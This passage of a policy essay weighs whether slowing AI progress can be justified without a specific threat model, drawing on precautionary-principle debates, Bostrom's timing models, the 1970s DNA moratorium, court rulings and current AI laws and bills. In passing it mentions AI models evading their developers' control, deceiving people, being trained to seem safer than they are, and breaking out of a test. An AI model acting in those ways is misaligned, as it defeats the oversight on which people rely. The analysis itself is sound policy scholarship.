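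The philosopher Jeroen Hopster reports that Gardiner also limits the principle to "realistic outcomes". Hopster agrees that nobody should take precautions against "any dreamed-up catastrophe, however fanciful". A supporter of the argument from pace would therefore have to describe at least one realistic catastrophe, though not every step towards it.

Steel thinks Gardiner's principle avoids contradiction by becoming trivial, because nearly any sensible rule supports a protection against disaster that is certain to work and requires little sacrifice. Harder choices can produce different results under different rules. Suppose, with invented numbers, that going ahead with AI is worth 100 if it is safe and −50 if it is dangerous, while a slowdown that helps only a little is worth 40 and −30. Under maximin, the slowdown is better, because its worst outcome is −30 rather than −50. Under minimax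 regret, which people have also proposed as a reading of precaution, the better choice is the one with the smallest possible shortfall from the best available option. That choice is going ahead, which falls short by at most 20, whereas the slowdown could fall short by 60.

The law professor Matthew Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, uses maximin to answer Narayanan and Kapoor. Tokson argues that if a regulation reduces a meaningful risk of catastrophe, governments should adopt it without waiting for precise numbers. But maximin compares only the worst outcomes and ignores how likely they are. If extinction is possible with or without the regulation, the worst outcome is the same, so maximin gives no reason to regulate. Tokson's conclusion may still be right, but it depends on how much the regulation reduces the risk.

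Tokson also thinks people can roughly estimate the risk by multiplying the chances that researchers build AI more capable than people, that it pursues the wrong goals, and that it displaces humanity. People have some experience to draw on for each. AI already beats people at many narrow tasks, existing systems have behaved in ways their developers didn't want, and capable species have often driven others extinct. This is a reasonable way to estimate the risk, but it also outlines a threat model.

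### Remedies that fail their own test

The philosopher Neil Manson showed in 2002 that different combinations of damage, level of evidence and remedy produce many different precautionary principles. One version requires a remedy whenever a catastrophe is merely possible. Manson compares this version to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because even a tiny chance of an infinite reward is enough reason to. The usual reply to the wager is that there might instead be a god who punishes people for believing.

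Restricting AI and not restricting it could each lead to catastrophe, and these possibilities cancel out. AI might kill everyone, but so might an engineered plague that AI could have stopped if people hadn't delayed it. An appeal to unknown dangers alone doesn't answer this objection. Someone who argues from the pace of progress might have an answer if researchers find that safeguards are falling behind and that extra time would help, because that evidence would bear on only one of the two risks.

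Steel requires a precaution to be proportionate. The version of the precautionary principle that justifies a precaution must not also recommend against it, and among the precautions that pass this test, people should prefer the less costly. His example is the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which the principle couldn't justify if every version that recommended the invasion also recommended against it.

Whether an AI slowdown passes the first test depends on how much evidence the rule requires. If the rule is to avoid anything that could possibly cause a catastrophe, a slowdown fails, because it could possibly cause one too. If the rule requires some evidence of a route to catastrophe, the break-in at Hugging Face would count. There is less evidence that a short slowdown would cause a disaster, since the leading country would probably keep its lead after a pause of a few weeks. It would probably lose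 its lead if it paused alone for two years, and supporters of such a pause would have to show that letting a careless rival lead is less dangerous than continuing.

Applying Steel's preference for cheaper remedies requires more detail about the harm. Outside evaluators working inside AI companies cost far less than a pause. To justify the pause, its supporters have to explain which dangers the evaluators would miss, or why finding dangers wouldn't be enough to prevent them. They can do part of this without a threat model, for example by showing that evaluators can't finish testing one model before the next arrives. But they can't compare a pause with a remedy such as stronger computer security unless they know whether the danger comes from thieves, careless developers or the models themselves.

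### Bostrom's surgery patient

Sunstein's objection applies the same standard to the harms of delay as to the dangers of AI, but it doesn't show which are larger. Bostrom tries to weigh them in his 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a risky operation. The operation might kill the patient at once, but without it the disease eventually will. While humanity waits, 170,000 people die every day.

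His simplest model offers two choices, launching superintelligence now or never. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, Bostrom supposes that medicine keeps everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch kills everyone with probability x, it increases life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

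That is true if x is below 97%. This limit depends heavily on how much the medicine would extend life. If superintelligence raised the average remaining life only from 40 years to 60, the limit would be 33%.

Bostrom then considers delaying the launch while safety research reduces the danger, and adds three complications. People may care less about the distant future, so he discounts it at 3% a year. Life after a successful launch may be twice as good as life today. Extra years may be worth less to someone who already has many, since few people would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining life and dying at once. The table gives the best delay if research removes a tenth of the remaining danger each year.

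| Assumptions | Danger starts at 5% | At 20% | At 50% | At 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every year of life counts equally | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| Future discounted at 3% a year | None | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| The same, and later life is twice as good | None | None | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| The same, and extra years matter less | None | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

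Discounting makes the biggest difference to the choice between launching now and never launching. At 3% a year, 1,400 years of life count as about 33 and 40 years count as about 18, so the highest acceptable risk under Bostrom's formula falls from 97% to about 44%. The acceptable risk is still high in the model with all the complications included. If the risk starts at 50%, the best time to launch is after 8.4 years, with a 21% chance that everyone dies.

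Evidence that safety research is slow doesn't necessarily favour waiting. In the model, if research achieves nothing and every year of life counts equally, the best choice is to launch at once even at a 95% risk, because waiting wouldn't reduce the risk. If later years are discounted, the best choice is never to launch when the risk is 50% or more.

In a later version of the model, safety research goes fastest just after AGI exists, since researchers can then study the real system. Bostrom assumes the danger falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, then at 25% a year for the next year. If the danger starts at 20% or 50%, the best pause lasts 1.3 years. When the model also includes a choice of how quickly to reach AGI, the best choice is often to speed up, the opposite of what people who want to slow today's research are asking for.

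The simpler models also overstate the harm of a short delay. They assume everyone has the same chance of dying each year, so a life expectancy of 40 years implies that 2.5% of people die annually. At 170,000 deaths a day, the real figure is about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.75% of the world's population. For people alive today, a one-year delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance that AI kills everyone by more than about 0.75 percentage points. This assumes that AI would have prevented every death that year, which is generous, because new treatments take time to test and distribute.

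A year of safety research meets that fairly low threshold in Gan's model even when the total danger is only 1%. This result depends on the forecasters' guess about how productive the research is, and a loss of control might not kill everyone. So even a planner who cares only about people alive today could support a year's delay, but would need some idea of how large the danger is and how much the year would reduce it.

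### Who counts, and who consents

The main criticism of Bostrom's paper is that its moral assumption settles the answer in advance. The models count only the lives of people who already exist, so they treat extinction as no worse than the deaths of everyone alive. One critic on LessWrong wrote that if humanity should gamble as much as necessary on immortality for the current generation, and only AI can provide it, then of course humanity should gamble on AI. By the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have staked the future on any small chance of living forever.

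Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse this moral view as the whole truth, but thinks it may be part of a more plausible view, so its implications are worth working out. He also argued that governments spend far more on people alive now than on distant generations. The critic accepted that people care less about future generations but said this is very different from not caring whether there are any. The critic's distinction is the important one for policy, since few governments would be indifferent to a plan under which the current population lived happily and had no successors.

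Häggström objects in *Full speed ahead!* that Bostrom also leaves out most of what people want. Many care about what happens after their deaths, and few would accept a large chance of dying in 2030 in exchange for a chance to live to 1,000. Häggström thinks nobody should launch superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. This would also put the burden of proof on developers, but they would have to persuade the public instead of a regulator. Such a rule requires no threat model, though voters would presumably want to hear one before deciding.

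Matthew Barnett of Mechanize goes further than Bostrom. Commenting on the paper, he argued that policy should usually benefit the billions of people who are alive now or soon will be, and that a pause would probably seriously harm them by delaying medical progress. He objects to giving full weight to speculation about the next few million years. If more than 10^23 possible future people each count, everyone alive today counts for almost nothing by comparison. Barnett rejects any moral view with that result, even if AI is riskier than he believes.

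Another commenter replied that slowing research isn't the same as harming patients, since nobody sues a scientist for retiring a year before discovering a cure. Barnett answered that a government stopping companies by force is more like someone holding a gun to a surgeon's head. Steel's point that regulating is an action supports Barnett here, so the lost cures count against the restriction.

They don't settle the matter, because a catastrophe would kill the same patients. Barnett admits that his case for acceleration depends largely on the risk being low. His argument works well against people who would accept any delay for the sake of the distant future, but it is much weaker against the argument for restricting AI because of its pace, which doesn't rely on future generations.

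### The recombinant DNA moratorium

Biologists once paused a promising technology before it had hurt anyone. In the early 1970s they learned to join DNA from different species and grow it in bacteria. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to insert DNA into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The DNA would come from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents. Colleagues worried that the altered bacteria might escape and spread, and Berg postponed the experiment.

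In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would put DNA from tumour-causing or other animal viruses into bacteria. The scientists acknowledged that they had little data and were judging a potential danger. But they could name an organism, a route out of the laboratory and a type of disease, which is much of a threat model. They couldn't say how likely an outbreak was or how many people it would harm.

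The moratorium lasted about seven months. In February 1975 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work, although nobody had proved that the technique was safe. They matched the safeguards to the estimated danger of each experiment. Riskier work required more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside them. Researchers continued to put off the most dangerous experiments. The US National Institutes of Health issued detailed rules in 1976 and began to relax them within a few years, as experience and experiments suggested the danger was smaller than feared.

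Gardiner's conditions roughly held in this case. Nobody knew the probabilities, a delay of a few months would do little harm, and bacteria couldn't escape if nobody made them. The moratorium is therefore good evidence that people can reasonably act before they have proof of harm, but poor evidence for acting without a description of the harm. A warning that molecular biology was moving too fast would not have been enough, because laboratories needed a description of the harm to know which experiments to stop, and the scientists at Asilomar needed one to know what the safeguards had to contain.

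AI developers would find it harder to stop only the dangerous work. The training that makes a model better at fixing software also makes it better at attacking software, and nobody knows how to weaken a model so that it can't function outside a laboratory. Secure test environments can fail too, as the Hugging Face break-in showed.

The biologists also had much less to lose. Relatively few laboratories could do the experiments, most depended on public funding, and their researchers had other work to do in the meantime. Genentech, the first company to build a large business on the technique, wasn't founded until 1976, the year after the moratorium ended.

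## What courts and statutes require before a danger can be regulated

The biologists who paused their DNA experiments in 1974 did so voluntarily, so nobody had to defend the moratorium in court. A government that orders AI companies to stop can expect a lawsuit. The evidence it would need depends on who made the rule. American judges expect a regulatory agency to have evidence of a real danger, but require very little from Congress. European judges let institutions act before a danger is proven, as long as they have more than a guess.

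### The benzene decision

Benzene, an industrial chemical, causes leukaemia in workers who breathe a lot of it. In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US agency for workplace safety, cut the legal limit in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. The agency had good evidence that benzene was harmful at high concentrations, but very little that it was harmful at 10 parts per million. But OSHA presumed that no amount of a carcinogen is safe unless someone clearly proves otherwise, so it set limits as low as industry could manage.

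The Supreme Court struck down the new limit in *Industrial Union Department, AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980). In the main opinion, Justice John Paul Stevens read the workplace safety law as requiring OSHA to find, before setting any limit, that workers faced a significant risk and that a change in practices would reduce it. OSHA also had the burden of proving that long-term exposure to 10 parts per million was more likely than not to pose a significant risk. Only two other justices joined the passage on the burden of proof, but Environmental Law Reporter's *Industrial Union Dept. AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Inst* notes that Justice Powell, in a separate opinion, also thought OSHA had failed to meet its burden.

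OSHA could meet this standard without calculating an exact probability or waiting for deaths. It could rely on any reputable body of scientific opinion and make cautious assumptions. Stevens wrote that a one in a billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water clearly isn't significant, but that a reasonable person might well think a one in a thousand chance of dying from petrol fumes is.

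OSHA might even have won with its opponents' figures. An industry witness estimated that exposure at the old limit would cause at most two deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers. Over a working life of 45 years, that comes to 15 deaths, or one worker in 2,000. This is half the risk of one in 1,000 that Stevens gave as an example of a risk that might be significant. OSHA refused to rely on the estimate and didn't offer its own. In 1987 it adopted the same limit of 1 part per million, this time with an estimate of the risk.

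Stevens also worried that OSHA's reasoning would let it impose enormous costs for each of the thousands of known or suspected carcinogens that employers used, without showing much benefit. Critics of restricting AI because of its rapid progress make the same objection when they say that the argument would also have justified restricting printing and electricity.

An agency that relied only on the pace of AI progress would probably lose under this test. It could show that companies were releasing models faster than evaluators could examine them, but it would not have identified a particular risk. It would need to name at least a type of harm, such as cyberattacks by AI agents, and offer evidence that the harm could happen. It would also have to show that slower progress would reduce the danger, the condition that Gan's model tests.

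A low probability wouldn't necessarily prevent regulation. The forecasting specialists' median estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38%, nearly four times Stevens's one in a thousand. The agency would have more trouble showing that such an estimate had enough scientific support, and Narayanan and Kapoor deny that it does.

The test is also hard to apply when the risk is uncertain. Suppose an agency thinks there is a 40% chance that a new kind of model carries a 1 in 10 risk of disaster, and a 60% chance that it carries none. The model is more likely than not to be harmless, so the agency seems to fail the test. Yet the overall chance of disaster is 4%, forty times the risk in Stevens's example. Stevens didn't say whether an agency may average its uncertainty like this, which could decide a case about AI, where much of the danger comes from not knowing.

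An agency needs less evidence to require information-gathering than to set a limit. Stevens wrote that OSHA could require air monitoring and medical tests for workers exposed to concentrations below the legal limit, to check whether it had set the limit correctly. OSHA later required health checks, but not lower dust limits, in mills that process cottonseed. According to a U.S. Department of Justice brief, the government had too little evidence that lower limits would reduce a significant risk, but medical experts unanimously recommended the checks, partly to find out how large the risk was. By the same reasoning, an AI agency could probably place evaluators inside companies even if its evidence were too weak to justify a pause.

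### What Congress can do that an agency can't

In the benzene case, the Court interpreted one law, and Congress can write a different one. Stevens noted that Congress had sometimes made companies prove that a substance was safe. Congress could also make AI companies prove that their systems are safe, which would put the most demanding version of the precautionary principle into law.

Courts would hardly examine the evidence for a law restricting AI because of its rapid progress if they treated it as ordinary economic regulation. In *FCC v. Beach Communications* (1993), a dispute over which cable television systems needed a local franchise, the Supreme Court held that such a law stands if anyone can conceive of a rational basis for it. Congress may rely on "rational speculation unsupported by evidence or empirical data". The claim that AI is advancing faster than anyone can control it would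 easily meet this standard.

American courts don't require Congress to give reasons that people could assess, so Narayanan and Kapoor's principle that a state must do so is a claim about good government. Tokson objects that the principle, taken seriously, would invalidate a huge number of existing laws. That may be so, but a law can be constitutional and still be bad policy.

Other parts of the Constitution could make a restriction on AI harder to defend. Companies might argue that computer code or a model's answers are protected speech, and judges examine limits on speech much more closely than most other laws. A criminal law must also tell developers clearly what they may not do, though it doesn't have to explain what harm would result.

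Congress also risks violating the Constitution if it leaves too much to an agency. Stevens warned that if OSHA could regulate without finding a significant risk, the law might be an unconstitutional "sweeping delegation of legislative power". Justice William Rehnquist voted against the benzene limit because he thought Congress had given OSHA too little guidance. The Court hasn't struck down a federal law on this ground since the 1930s, but in recent years it has required agencies to point to clear authority for decisions of great economic importance. An existing agency would therefore struggle to slow the whole AI industry under an old, general safety law.

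Once an agency has found a significant risk, as the benzene test requires, it may not have to weigh costs against benefits. In 1981 the U.S. Supreme Court rejected the textile industry's argument that OSHA had to do so, and upheld most of the agency's limits on cotton dust. Under some laws, an agency can set limits as strict as the industry can feasibly meet.

### Pfizer and the precautionary principle in Europe

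The EU's founding treaties name the precautionary principle in their article on the environment but don't define it. Judges have worked out most of its meaning and also applied it to human health. In December 1998 EU governments banned four antibiotics as additives in animal feed. One was virginiamycin, which farmers used to make animals grow faster. Pfizer, the world's only producer of the drug, challenged the ban in court.

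The governments feared that bacteria in animals would become resistant to the drug and pass that resistance to bacteria in people, leaving doctors with one less treatment. Some of the evidence was weak, as Segnana (2002) explains in *The Precautionary Principle*. Danish doctors weren't yet using this class of antibiotics on people, and Denmark conceded in its own report that there was no acute threat to public health. The EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition concluded that the data didn't justify a ban. Denmark then submitted an experiment on live rats as evidence that resistance could transfer, and the committee replied that the experiment added nothing new.

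The EU's Court of First Instance nevertheless upheld the ban in September 2002, rejecting all of Pfizer's claims, according to UNEP (2002), the United Nations' environment agency. The judges held that the institutions didn't need conclusive evidence that the risk was real or of how serious it was. But a ban couldn't rest on a "purely hypothetical approach to the risk, founded on mere conjecture". The institutions first had to have independent experts assess the likelihood and severity of the harm as thoroughly as possible.

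Politicians could then decide how much risk was acceptable. They could reject their own scientific committee's conclusions if they gave reasons that met at least the same scientific standard. The judges would intervene only if the institutions had made an obvious error. Segnana thinks this is the right division of labour, because scientists have no democratic mandate to decide which risks a society should take.

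The judges described antibiotic resistance as virtually irreversible and accepted that the EU could protect drugs that doctors rarely used. This resembles the argument from option value, since a drug that doctors don't need today may be valuable later.

The judges were also flexible about which evidence counted. In a companion case brought by the company Alpharma, the European Commission hadn't asked its scientific committee about the antibiotic in question. The judges accepted its reliance on the committee's opinions on the other antibiotics and on general reports about resistance. An AI regulator could similarly argue that evidence from one company's models is relevant to another's.

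The argument from pace would do better here than under the benzene test, because the institutions wouldn't have to show that a significant risk was more likely than not. METR's doubts about Anthropic's safeguards and the break-in at Hugging Face are at least evidence that control can fail. But experts can't assess how likely and how serious a harm is until someone has said roughly what it is. The threat model behind the feed ban included every step, and the uncertainty was about whether and how often those steps would happen. A ban justified only by unknown dangers would almost certainly count as conjecture.

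### California's list of catastrophes

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has applied since January 2026. It concerns "catastrophic risk", which it limits to a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of the following:

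- given expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human supervision;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

Amodei's botnet would qualify, since the agents would be attacking computers unsupervised and causing far more than $1 billion of damage. Vredenburgh's slow weakening of institutions wouldn't, because it involves no single incident. The third item comes closest to the worry about pace. It doesn't specify how a model would escape control, but it does require a minimum amount of damage.

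This is the most detailed definition in any of the AI laws discussed here, but SB 53 requires fairly little of companies. The largest developers must publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, and developers must report serious safety incidents to the state. They don't need permission to train or release a model. The law covers any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, whether or not the model has shown a dangerous ability.

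A federal law could override California's. In 2025 President Trump issued an executive order calling for a national policy framework for AI, and a Senate bill listed in AIP's *States’ Right to Regulate AI Act of 2025* (2025) would deny the order funding. The order can't repeal a state law by itself, though the administration can challenge one in court. Members of Congress have drafted competing national rules. Senator Marsha Blackburn's bill is meant to eliminate differences between state rules, according to its long title. A House draft outlined in the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* would put a definition of catastrophic risk into federal law. In September 2026 Congress was still struggling to agree on even modest AI regulation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban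 artificial superintelligence* (2026).

### Systemic risk in the EU AI Act

EU lawmakers first designed the AI Act around uses. It bans some, such as social scoring, puts strict conditions on high-risk ones, such as hiring, and leaves most others alone (Fry, 2025). In *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, Fry argues that this approach assumes regulators can estimate how likely and how bad each harm is, which nobody can do for some AI systems. She draws on the regulation scholars Julia Black and Robert Baldwin, who say a regulator must begin by defining what the risk is and to whom. A regulator can't define either from the pace of AI progress alone.

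General-purpose models fit this scheme badly because people can use them for almost anything. Lawmakers therefore added separate rules for models with "systemic risk". Such a risk must be specific to a model's "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must also have a significant effect on the EU market, either because the model reaches so many people or because of actual or "reasonably foreseeable" harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

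The types of harm in that definition are so broad that they exclude very little. The main test is whether a model is at the frontier. The Act presumes that it is if training it took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. A developer can try to show that its model is an exception, but it has to supply the arguments and so bears part of the burden of proof.

Once a model is covered, its developer must evaluate it, assess and reduce its systemic risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. A 2025 code of practice, which companies can follow to show compliance, names four risks that they must always consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. So the EU decides which models to regulate without a threat model, then requires their developers to work on one. These duties have applied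 since August 2025, and the Commission has had the power to enforce them with fines since August 2026. The postponement agreed in 2026 applied to high-risk uses, not to these duties.

### Precursors to superintelligence

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September 2026 by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would go much further. It would permanently outlaw superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Companies would have to submit plans before developing an advanced system and get approval before releasing it, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Some violations would carry up to 20 years in prison.

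The sponsors' definition of superintelligence has changed. Sanders and Casar's early summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included any system that can "match or exceed" human abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. When they unveiled the bill, they defined superintelligence as exceeding human abilities "across most domains", as quoted in Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. Some people would say that today's best models already meet the first definition, but far fewer would say they meet the second. Both versions also cover a system capable of disempowering humanity, but this criterion describes an outcome without specifying how it would happen.

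The precursor traits matter more at present, because someone could break that part of the law without building a superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) explains that the bill defines a precursor as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence and lists six. The bill would ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of them. The first is the ability to automate AI research and development or "greatly accelerate" it. Others include the ability to help design weapons of mass destruction, hack into computers by getting around restrictions, deceive people, and modify its own functions.

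Helping to design a weapon is part of a familiar threat model. Speeding up AI research isn't harmful in itself, but the sponsors would ban it because of what it might produce. This comes very close to writing the argument from pace into criminal law. The words "could lead to" set no minimum probability, so an agency that tried to impose such a ban under a law like OSHA's would almost certainly lose in court. Congress could probably do it if the wording were clear enough.

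Reason, a libertarian magazine, argues that the bill isn't clear. The bill mentions recursive self-improvement once and never defines it. People could disagree about whether the doubling in speed that METR estimated at Anthropic counts as "greatly" accelerating research. The sponsors have said that today's models can automate research and hack into computers, so by their description the bill would outlaw products that companies already sell. Casar told reporters that the bill wouldn't pause all AI. It would exempt AI with none of the prohibited traits, but a ban on every system that can deceive people could reach well beyond frontier models.

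The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. In November Casar said a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement would be a priority in the next Congress and might attract Republicans. A narrower bill would drop most of the conventional dangers and keep the one most closely tied to the pace of AI progress, so its wording would matter even more.

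### Regulating by proxy

Two other Senate bills are even less specific about the harm. Sanders's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress protects the public from "the dangers of artificial intelligence". Senator Josh Hawley's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) cites "rapidly advancing" capabilities as a source of significant risks, though it also lists areas at risk, including national security and the labour market. It would set up a federal programme to evaluate advanced AI, which is more suitable than a ban when nobody has clearly identified the danger.

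Lawmakers who can't measure a danger directly regulate something they can measure or describe instead.

| Law or bill | Danger | Proxy | Main effect | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Listed events, with minimum damage | More than 10^26 training operations | Published plans and incident reports | In force |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk rules | Broad harm to health, safety, rights or society | More than 10^25 training operations | Testing, risk reduction and incident reports | In force |
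| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Superintelligence | Any of six traits | Ban, pause and advance approval | Not law |
| Data Center Moratorium Act | "The dangers of artificial intelligence" | New data centres | Halt to construction | Not law |

Governments can legally regulate AI without a threat model. The clearest example is the EU AI Act, which is in force and regulates frontier AI without first specifying how it would cause harm. SB 53 does so only in part, because its coverage of models depends on compute but it lists the catastrophes developers must plan for.

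But both laws mostly require companies to investigate and report, and neither stops them from improving their models. The bills with the heaviest restrictions describe the danger most loosely. Four examples are too few to establish a rule, and the sponsors of the stricter bills may be more worried. Still, the benzene and cottonseed cases would suggest the opposite pattern, since the government needed better evidence for a limit than for a health check.

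None of these proxies measures pace. Training compute and data centres indicate how large AI systems are or could become, and most of the six traits are abilities that a model either has or lacks. Once a company crosses the EU's threshold, its legal position stays the same whether it then improves its models slowly or quickly. Only the clause on accelerating AI research refers to speed, and it does not define "greatly".

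## Which policies each argument can justify

Governments worried about the speed of AI progress can do anything from making companies publish their safety plans to stopping AI development worldwide. Five questions help to compare the options:

1. What triggers the rule?
2. What ends it?
3. What does someone have to measure to enforce it?
4. What would people lose if the fear behind it turned out to be wrong?
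5. Does it work without a threat model?

People who can't describe a specific danger from rapid AI progress have the best case for rules that would do little harm if there were no danger. Their case weakens as a rule's harms grow, because they can't show that its benefits outweigh them.

### Disclosure and embedded evaluators

Outside evaluators can start work without knowing what they will find. Under Amodei's plan, they would examine a company's finished models and how it trains them. They would have offices, access badges and company laptops, according to The Times of Israel's *The problem with slowing down AI*. Amodei takes the idea from banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's own staff.

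In October Anthropic gave six METR employees this kind of access, as it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The company can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. If AI turned out to be harmless, companies would have lost only some staff time and perhaps a few secrets, so the rule could stay in force without anyone deciding in advance what would end it.

Evaluators could also test the argument from pace itself by counting the harmful actions that get past a company's supervisors. The AI Futures Project, in *How to pace the US frontier*, suggests that companies also disclose how they divide their compute and whether they have trained models to seem safer than they are.

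But evaluators can't prevent much on their own. OpenAI's staff had a warning before the Hugging Face break-in and let the test continue. To prevent that kind of incident, a rule would have to attach consequences to a bad finding, such as making the company shut down the model until it fixes the fault. Someone then has to decide which faults are serious enough to trigger those consequences, and that takes at least a rough idea of the harm they could cause.

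### Resilience

In their 2025 paper for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to concentrate on resilience, which means preparing in advance to limit the damage when harm occurs. Some of the measures they propose would help whatever AI turns out to be like. Governments could hire more technical experts, protect whistleblowers, require companies to report incidents, and encourage software developers to use AI to find flaws before attackers do.

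Other measures would help only if AI develops like earlier technologies. For example, making powerful models freely available gives defenders better tools and keeps a few companies from controlling those models, but it could also make a superintelligence harder to contain. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend such measures cautiously and want governments to be ready to change their policies.

"AI as Normal Technology" opposes most attempts to limit who can have powerful AI. It argues that many organisations already know how to build capable models and training keeps getting cheaper, so governments would need increasingly intrusive surveillance to stop them. Terrorists can also ignore licensing rules. If everyone relies on a few approved models, a flaw in one exposes everyone who uses it, much as computer worms could spread widely in the 2000s because so many machines ran Microsoft Windows. Having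 fewer companies developing frontier models would also mean fewer researchers with the access they need to study the dangers.

Most of these objections are much stronger against rules about who may build AI than against rules about how fast the leading companies may improve it. Slowing the leading companies would let smaller ones catch up, which would make the market less concentrated. The objection about surveillance still applies to any slowdown meant to last decades, because more people could break the rule as training got cheaper.

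Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, doubt that resilience is enough. Attackers may have a lasting advantage with some technologies, such as biological weapons. Even if defenders can eventually secure every important computer system, AI may be able to attack some before defenders reach them. The thousands of unfixed software flaws on Anthropic's list are a small example.

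A government can take general resilience measures, such as hiring experts, without knowing what will go wrong. More specific measures also require some idea of the threat, because without one the government has no basis for choosing between stockpiling vaccines and protecting the power grid.

### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold triggers a safeguard when a model shows a certain ability in tests. Nine of the twelve leading AI companies have set thresholds, but they have no common benchmark, according to The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026).

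To choose which ability a threshold should measure, someone has to link that ability to a harm. A threshold for Amodei's botnet might depend on whether agents can keep control of hijacked computers for a week while the owners try to remove them, because a botnet that disappears within an hour does much less damage. Someone who had never thought of the botnet would have no reason to test for this.

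The link also has to be clear enough to settle disputes. In August 2026 Senator Sanders wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, reminding them that they had promised to stop development under certain conditions. Mowshowitz reproduces the letter in *The Pacing of the Frontier*. OpenAI had said that if its models reached a "critical" level of capability, it would halt further development until it had strong safeguards. Sanders argued that AI had reached that level. OpenAI did apply its critical threshold to a model called Astra and locked it down, but it had no interest in a long pause. Each company interprets its own threshold, so Sanders had no way to hold OpenAI to his reading.

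Thresholds can also discourage developers from looking for dangerous abilities if finding one brings new obligations, as Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) point out in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*. Such abilities may also appear in the middle of training, when they are hardest to measure.

A threshold for the automation of AI research suits the argument from pace better than other kinds of threshold, because it targets the ability that makes progress accelerate. IFP, a Washington think tank, proposes one. If a company crossed it, the government would encourage the company to move compute and staff from that research to new applications of AI or to safety work. But IFP would set the threshold only after working out which research activities are likely to pose severe risks, and that analysis requires a threat model.

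### Compute thresholds and company size

Regulators can find out how much compute a company plans to use to train a model before anyone knows what the model will be able to do. That makes compute a convenient trigger for restrictions, but nobody has shown that models become dangerous at 10^26 operations or at any other threshold.

Ball and Ramakrishnan think training compute is becoming a worse proxy, though they don't object to proxies in general. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that reasoned before answering and beat many frontier models at coding. Its training almost certainly took fewer than 10^26 operations. The total is also hard to define, because it could include or exclude the compute that generates artificial training data, or the part of a failed run that the company has to repeat, so a company near the threshold would choose whichever definition kept it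 below.

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three every year. At that rate, a developer could match one of today's 10^26-operation models with only 10^24 operations in a little over four years. A regulator would have to keep lowering the compute threshold to cover the same abilities, while a growing number of ordinary models would exceed it as chips became cheaper.

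Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate companies instead of models. In their example, the rules cover any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research. American regulators often treat banks this way, because a bank's carelessness can suddenly make a safe product risky. They approve drugs one at a time, because a manufacturer is unlikely to do anything that makes a pill more dangerous after it leaves the factory.

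Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach covers dangers that don't come from any single model, such as a company letting a foreign government steal a valuable algorithm, or running hundreds of small models together, each below the compute threshold. Regulators also wouldn't have to decide when an updated model counts as new, because the company could report on all its models at regular intervals. And a company couldn't avoid the rules by failing to test its models.

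A company might split itself up to stay below $1 billion, but courts already have ways of dealing with that, and it would be obvious with so few companies at the frontier. A harder problem is what to do if dangerous abilities spread to developers far behind the leaders. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer to it.

A spending trigger determines which companies the government regulates, but not what it requires of them. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention possibilities ranging from disclosure to the constant inspection that nuclear power stations face, but don't choose between them. The argument from pace easily justifies disclosure. Constant inspection would be much harder to justify without saying what the AI equivalent of a meltdown is.

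### Four ways to pace the frontier

The July letter asked for tools to pace the frontier but didn't describe any. About a week later, the AI Futures Project described four that the US government could enforce through auditors inside the companies. The figures are examples:

1. **Temporary pause.** Companies use all their compute to serve customers and none to improve their models.
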